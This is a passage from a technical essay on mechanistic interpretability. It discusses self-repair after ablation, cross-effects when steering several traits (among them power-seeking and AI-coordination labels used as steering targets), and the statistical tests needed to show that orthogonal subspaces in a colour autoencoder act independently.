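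Self-repair makes tests of independence ambiguous. If a behavior survives the removal of a subspace, it may never have depended on that subspace, or something else may have taken over after the removal. For example, three attention heads normally help write the correct name to the output when GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about Mary and John. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together.

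Gong and colleagues prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They instead measure the effect of removing each component twice, once with the three main heads in place and once without them, and rank components by how much the effect grows when those heads are gone. This ranking scored 0.94 at finding the eight backups, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. A researcher who finds no cross-effect between two subspaces could use the same check to look for a hidden one.

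Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of the components that seem to take over were active all along. Instead of simply removing a signal, they set it to a series of strengths λ, where 1 is normal, 0 carries no information about the answer and −1 is reversed. They found that a later component's contribution to the answer follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

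A hypothetical component with own = 1 and γ = −2 contributes −1 in the intact model, so it works against the answer. When the signal is removed, it contributes +1. To an experimenter who only removed the signal, this would look like a backup switching on, although the component followed the same rule throughout.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models that judged whether statements were true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The fitted lines also predicted held-out responses at half strength, with a typical error of 9 percent of each component's range.

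The weights partly predicted the size of the slope, which tended to be larger when the direction the earlier component writes lined up with the weights the later component reads with (rank correlation 0.73). As in the coin network, the angle that mattered was between writing and reading directions. The main evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, though, and Rushing and Nanda had concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

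### Steering several traits at once

Steering means changing a model's behavior by altering its activations while it runs, usually by adding a vector associated with a trait. Steering two traits at once directly tests whether they are independent, because if they are, the strength of one shouldn't affect the other. The vectors often aren't orthogonal. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports cosines from −0.45, between a concise and an expert tone, to 0.46, between a casual and an empathetic one.

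Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, measured the cross-effects in Llama 2 7B. Their method makes two changes to ordinary steering. It switches to coordinates in which each trait has its own axis, and it sets the activation to a chosen position on each axis instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. They also tried setting the positions one after the other in the original coordinates. The table shows how much the score for one trait varied (its average standard deviation) as they changed the steering of another:

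| Trait measured, trait varied | Cosine | Ordinary pushing | Setting, measured trait first | Setting, measured trait second | Setting in new coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs, seeking power | 0.87 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Average of ten strongly correlated combinations | 0.76 | 1.51 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Seeking wealth, short-sightedness | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

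The full method reduced the average cross-effect for correlated traits by 45 percent. The range over which the measured trait could be steered roughly doubled, so weaker steering doesn't explain the reduction.

However, the new coordinates don't seem to be the main reason for the improvement. Setting positions in the original coordinates averaged 0.67 over the two orders, lower than 0.83. The advantage of the new coordinates is that the order no longer matters. Wealth and short-sightedness were already almost at right angles, but ordinary pushing still produced a cross-effect of 0.57, and setting positions reduced it to about 0.2 with or without the new coordinates.

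The new axes are orthogonal only in the new coordinates. Steering moves the activation along the original vectors, which are about 30 degrees apart for power and coordination, and the next layer receives the activation in the original coordinates. Ogasawara and colleagues acknowledge that some interference remains. When they used their method to make the model warmer and less sycophantic, it chose the warm answer 43 percent of the time, more than the 30 percent with ordinary steering of both traits but less than the 61.5 percent without steering.

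Forcing steering vectors to be orthogonal can weaken their effect. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that strict orthogonality between all its personality vectors substantially reduced their effect, so it applied the constraint only to pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. The paper attributes the reduction to some traits sharing structure that the model needs to respond coherently. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) uses a penalty instead of a strict constraint, so that related traits can keep some overlap if that improves performance.

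Cross-effects also depend on the strength of the intervention. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) steered several models toward positive sentiment by changing between 1 and 50 features per direction. With 20 features, the effect on other attributes was modest. With 50, a classifier's confidence that one model's text was formal rose from 57.7 to 94.5 percent, although the steering did not target formality.

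Ghasemi and colleagues try to limit side effects by rotating activations instead of adding to them. They split an activation h into a part h_in, inside a subspace that contains all the chosen traits, and an orthogonal remainder h_⊥. If t is a direction of length 1 that combines the traits needing correction, the new activation is

h′ = ‖h_in‖ t + h_⊥

The rotation preserves the total length, so it doesn't trigger the rescaling that contributes to self-repair. It also leaves the remainder unchanged, but only at the point of the rotation, because the next layer computes its output from all of h′ and can write the result anywhere, including outside the trait subspace.

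## Evidence that would falsify independence

Fraser and Wielopolski based their conclusion about grays on one network. A clear cross-effect in that network would refute it, and results from other networks have no bearing on it. Different evidence is needed to answer the broader questions most readers will have, such as whether the training method reliably separates hue from gray, or whether right angles lead to independence in networks generally.

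### One network, one method or all networks

A claim about a training method concerns how often a result occurs across networks. Suppose the claim is that at most 5 percent of networks trained with the hue-plane penalty need that plane to reproduce grays. One such network wouldn't refute the claim. If the true rate were 5 percent, a sample of 60 networks would contain three of them on average, and seven or more only about 3 percent of the time. Finding seven would therefore be good evidence against the claim.

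What if all 60 pass? The highest failure rate p that would still give a clean sweep one time in twenty satisfies

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 0.049. Sixty clean networks would therefore only just support the claim. A single clean network says almost nothing about the rate, particularly if the researchers picked it as the best of 60.

Failures across seeds can also come from the intervention. Weight ablation of red's dimension worked well in some networks and badly in others. In an update to *concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, Fraser reports that this variation disappeared once the deletion sent red to a defined target. If networks fail under one method of removal but pass under a better one, the first method caused the failures.

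The broadest claim, that orthogonal subspaces always act independently, is false. The refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found in language models were exactly orthogonal and still affected each other. Testing whether orthogonal subspaces usually act independently would require a sample of networks and pairs of concepts, chosen before anyone measured the angles between their subspaces. One good example is enough to show that a network can keep two concepts independent, and failures in other cases would not refute this.

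### Double dissociation

In neuropsychology, a double dissociation occurs when one patient has lost ability X but kept Y, and another has lost Y but kept X. The first patient alone is little evidence that the abilities are separate, since Y may be easier and survive any moderate injury. The equivalent in a network is that removing subspace A damages concept a but spares b, while removing subspace B damages b but spares a.

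The color experiment removed the hue plane but did not run the reverse test of removing the gray plane. If a network stored gray information in both planes, removing the hue plane would leave the grays intact, because the decoder could use the copy in the gray plane, and the errors for the grays could look just like the published ones. Removing the gray plane would also leave the grays intact, which would expose the copy in the hue plane that the published test can't detect.

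Informational independence also predicts that no decoder can read hue from the gray plane, or lightness from the hue plane, better than by guessing. A nonlinear decoder that succeeded would refute this, even if the network never used the information. If the layout is as claimed, vividness fails this test, because the activations have a fixed length and a decoder can therefore read vividness from the gray plane.

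### Do the two kinds of damage add up?

If two subspaces do separate jobs, removing both should do as much damage as the two removals added together:

D(A and B) = D(A) + D(B)

Removing both subspaces together may have a different effect from the sum of removing each alone. A larger effect suggests that each subspace could compensate for the loss of the other, while a smaller effect suggests that both removals destroyed some of the same information.

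The result depends on the scale used to measure the damage. Suppose a language model gives the right word log-odds of 4, a probability of 98 percent, and each removal lowers the log-odds by 3. Either removal alone reduces the probability to 73 percent, a drop of 25 points. Both together reduce it to 12 percent, a drop of 86 points. The damage is exactly additive in log-odds, but in probabilities the joint drop is 1.7 times the sum of the separate drops. Anyone using this test has to choose the scale beforehand and justify it.

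The color autoencoder has a different problem. Removing both planes removes all four latent dimensions, so the decoder receives the same activation for every color, and weight ablation would try to divide zero by zero. Swapping components between two colors avoids this. Take a dark red, (0.5, 0, 0), and a light green, (0.5, 1, 0.5), which are equally vivid. Giving the dark red the green's hue component should produce a dark green, (0, 0.5, 0). Giving it the green's gray component should produce a pink, (1, 0.5, 0.5). Swapping both produces the light green's own activation, so additivity requires

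dark green + pink − dark red = light green

which holds in RGB: (0, 0.5, 0) + (1, 0.5, 0.5) − (0.5, 0, 0) = (0.5, 1, 0.5). If the outputs of the two single swaps don't satisfy this equation, the network is combining hue and gray in some way that separate subspaces don't explain. As with any such swap, the two colors' hue components must be about equally long.

### New combinations and later layers

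A separation that holds only for the inputs used to find it is weak evidence of independence. The autoencoder's training grid contained every combination of hue and lightness, so a stricter experiment would leave some out. For example, it could train on other greens and other light colors but no light greens, then repeat the interventions on light greens.

Pach and colleagues did something similar in FLUX. They built their conversion between latent coordinates and HSL from just eight colors (six vivid hues, black and white), then used it to steer images toward light and dark versions of many hues. The steering worked well, which supports a regular layout, but they didn't measure the cross-effects.

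The separation should also persist in later layers, so suppressing A at one layer should leave the signal for b at its normal value in every layer after it. The color autoencoder's decoder has a hidden layer of 16 units between the latent space and the output, but neither the paper nor its hue notebooks report what happens there.

In FLUX, what a color subspace encodes depends on the stage of generation. Pach and colleagues found that the latent activations start near middle gray and move outward as the image forms, mainly along the coordinates for lightness and saturation. At an intermediate step such as step 9, those coordinates therefore depend on both the eventual color and how far generation has progressed, even if they encode only color in the finished image. Pach and colleagues had to correct for this with a shift and a scale for each step, estimated from 26 images of plain walls.

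### "No significant effect" is not "no effect"

A significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if the true effect were zero. When measurements are few or noisy, hardly any result would be surprising, so a careless experiment can easily produce "no significant cross-effect".

In one hypothetical experiment, a researcher removes the hue plane from ten networks, and the gray error rises by 6 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 12. The rise isn't significantly different from zero, but the 90 percent confidence interval runs from −1 to 13 percent, so the true effect could easily be large. In a second experiment, she tests 60 networks and finds an average rise of 1 percent, with a standard deviation of 3. This rise is significant but tiny, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.6 percent. If she relied on significance alone, she would reject independence only in the second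 experiment, even though it is the better evidence for independence.

The remedy is to decide in advance how large a cross-effect must be to matter, and to count a result as support for independence only if the whole interval falls below that tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the second experiment supports independence, the first is inconclusive, and an interval entirely above 5 percent would refute independence. A trained network is unlikely to have a cross-effect of exactly zero, so without a tolerance the claim is either false from the start or impossible to test.

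Tests on a single network have little sampling error because the weights are fixed and the same color always gives the same output. One can therefore run a dense grid of colors through the network and report the largest cross-effect.

*Experiment 2.7* made its prediction in advance, but predicted only "low loss on unsaturated colors" and gave no number for "low". Theory also doesn't fully constrain the selectivity scores. Fraser and Wielopolski derive a square law for the errors after suppression, but they don't derive the exponents they use for weight ablation (3 for red and 2.3 for hue), which makes a good fit easier to get.

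Fraser's transformer experiments are stricter. According to the updates to the proposal, Fraser fixed the methods, hypotheses and pass criteria of six experiments before running them, and several hypotheses failed. These failures are reassuring because they show that a hypothesis could fail the criteria.

### A tolerance for the grays

The paper's table lists the rise in error for black, middle gray and white as 0.00, so each is below 0.005. The smallest damage to a chromatic color under weight ablation was about 0.16. From the table alone, the cross-effect on these grays is therefore less than about 3 percent of the smallest intended effect.

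The three percent limit is less strict than it sounds because it applies to squared errors. A squared error of 0.005 corresponds to about 0.07 per channel, and one of 0.16 to 0.4 per channel, so the same limit is about 18 percent when measured as a distance between colors.

The unrounded errors in *Experiment 2.7.1* are much smaller than the limit, and all five grays would pass a tolerance of 1 percent of the smallest intended effect. Only black would pass if the rule were instead that no gray's error may more than double. Under weight ablation, white's error rose elevenfold and light gray's rose by a factor of 22, from 0.00001 to about 0.0002. Comparing the damage with the intended effect seems more sensible, because the baseline errors are so close to zero that doubling them means little. But the rule should be chosen before the results are seen, because it is easy to justify a rule already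 known to give the desired result.

Whatever the tolerance, the test needs chromatic colors. Black, middle gray and white have no hue to remove, so they can't show whether the lightness of a chromatic color survives. Under suppression, the dark red and the pink from earlier should turn into two different grays, with means of 1/6 and 2/3. If they turned into the same gray, that would refute the claim.

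### What removing the gray plane should do

The missing half of the double dissociation is to ablate the third and fourth latent dimensions. Geometry predicts the outcome in some detail. Write an activation as

ẑ = (h cos θ, h sin θ, g cos φ, g sin φ), with h² + g² = 1

where θ is the hue angle, φ gives the position along the grays, and h and g are the lengths of the two components. Ablating the last two dimensions leaves (h cos θ, h sin θ, 0, 0), and scaling this back to length 1 gives

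(cos θ, sin θ, 0, 0)

Both h and φ have disappeared, and θ is unchanged. The result lies on the hue circle, where the fully vivid colors are. So a dark red and a pale red should both become vivid red:

| Input | RGB | Predicted output | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0, 0) | Red | About 0 |
| Dark red | (0.5, 0, 0) | Red | 0.08 |
| Pink | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | Red | 0.17 |
| Middle gray | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Some vivid hue | 0.17 to 0.25 |
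| Black or white | (0, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 1) | Some vivid hue | 0.33 to 0.67 |

The grays should take arbitrary hues because the scaling magnifies whatever ablation leaves. Suppose the encoder's output for middle gray is (0.02, −0.01, 3, 4). Ablation leaves (0.02, −0.01, 0, 0), and scaling turns this into (0.89, −0.45, 0, 0), the activation of some vivid color. The leftover has no meaning, so a gray that turns bright green is not evidence that the network represented it as green. The hue should differ from one training run to the next. Very dark and very pale reds would have the same problem to a lesser degree, so the test should use colors with a reasonably long hue component.

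Two outcomes would count against independence. If the grays survived, the hue plane would hold a second copy of the gray information. If the dark red came out darker than the pink, the hue plane would still contain some lightness information.

If removing the gray plane caused a shift in hue that varied smoothly with lightness, it would show that the decoder needs the gray plane to get the hue right. Small random errors in hue wouldn't matter much. A smooth shift could arise if a color's angle in the hue plane also depended on its lightness, turning by 40 degrees as the mean goes from 0 to 1, and the decoder used the gray plane to correct for this. The intact network would reproduce every color perfectly, but removing the gray plane would remove the correction, shifting the pink about 13 degrees toward orange and the dark red 7 degrees toward magenta.

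Weight ablation suits this test better than suppression because it puts the muted red where the decoder has learned to decode vivid reds. Suppression would leave the muted red at length 0.6, inside the sphere.

Even a perfect result would show independence for hue at most, not for all chromatic information. On this sphere, removing the gray plane turns dark red into vivid red, and vividness is part of chromatic information.

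The earlier five-dimensional network with labels for desaturated colors would also suit the reverse test, because its training drew those colors into the last three dimensions, according to *Experiment 2.10*.

### Results that don't refute the claim

**Correlated factors.** In the RGB cube, the hue of a fully vivid color determines its gray part, so a fair decoding test needs colors in which the two vary independently. For a color of vibrancy V, the range of possible gray parts has a width of 1 − V, which is zero for pure red and 0.5 for the dark red and the pink. The ends of the range depend on the hue, but every color with a vibrancy of 0.5 or less can have any gray part between 1/3 and 2/3. Drawing the gray part from this range, and separately drawing a chromatic part with a vibrancy of 0.5 or less, makes the two statistically independent. If a decoder could still predict lightness from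 the hue plane, that would be evidence of leakage.

Independence is a claim about planes, so the directions of the axes within a plane don't matter. In Stable Diffusion, Arias and colleagues found that the two chromatic components ran from magenta to green and from blue to orange, whereas the axes that Ruderman and colleagues derived from natural scenes contrast red with green and yellow with blue. Rotating one pair toward the other doesn't change the chromatic plane. Santamaria and colleagues got mixed colors from single channels, but they could still recover a separate light-dark direction by combining channels. The mixed colors would count against such a direction if no combination recovered it.

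A cross-effect may only reflect the damage that any sufficiently large change would do to a network. *Make it SING* (2026) includes a useful control for this. It changes an image classifier's features by the same amount in three directions: one to which the final weights are insensitive, a random one, and one that strongly affects the output. Changes in the first direction had almost no effect, but random changes had a noticeable one. In a large network, a cross-effect is therefore weak evidence against independence unless it exceeds the effect of an equally large change in a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

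In four dimensions, removing a random plane should badly damage the representation of grays. If removing the hue plane did as much damage, the hue plane would hold as much information about grays as a random plane does, and the claim of independence would be wrong.

### Predictions and results so far

Most of these tests haven't appeared in the published work on either kind of network:

| Prediction | Result that would refute it | Color autoencoder | Image generators |
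|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the hue subspace spares pure grays | Gray error above the tolerance | Met, for five grays in one selected network | Untested |
| It also spares the gray parts of chromatic colors | Dark red and pink become the same gray | Untested directly; errors suggest it is met under suppression, but it failed under weight ablation | Untested |
| Removing the gray subspace spares hue | Hue shifts that vary with lightness | Untested | Untested |
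| Neither subspace reveals the other's concept | A decoder beats guessing on colors that combine freely | Untested for hue and lightness; fails for vividness if the layout is as claimed | Untested for hue and lightness; failed for shape, which one chromatic channel of Stable Diffusion also carries |
| The two kinds of damage add up | A joint effect larger or smaller than the sum | Untested | Untested |
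| The separation holds for new combinations | Cross-effects in combinations left out earlier | Untested | Untested; FLUX's color layout did extend from eight colors to others |
| The separation holds in later layers | The other concept's signal changes after the intervention | Untested in the decoder's hidden layer | Untested for lightness; failed for shape, since large color shifts alter edges |
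| The separation holds across training runs or models | More failures than the claimed rate allows | Untested; the notebook lists gray errors for one of 60 networks | Untested; several models share the layout, but nobody has compared their cross-effects |
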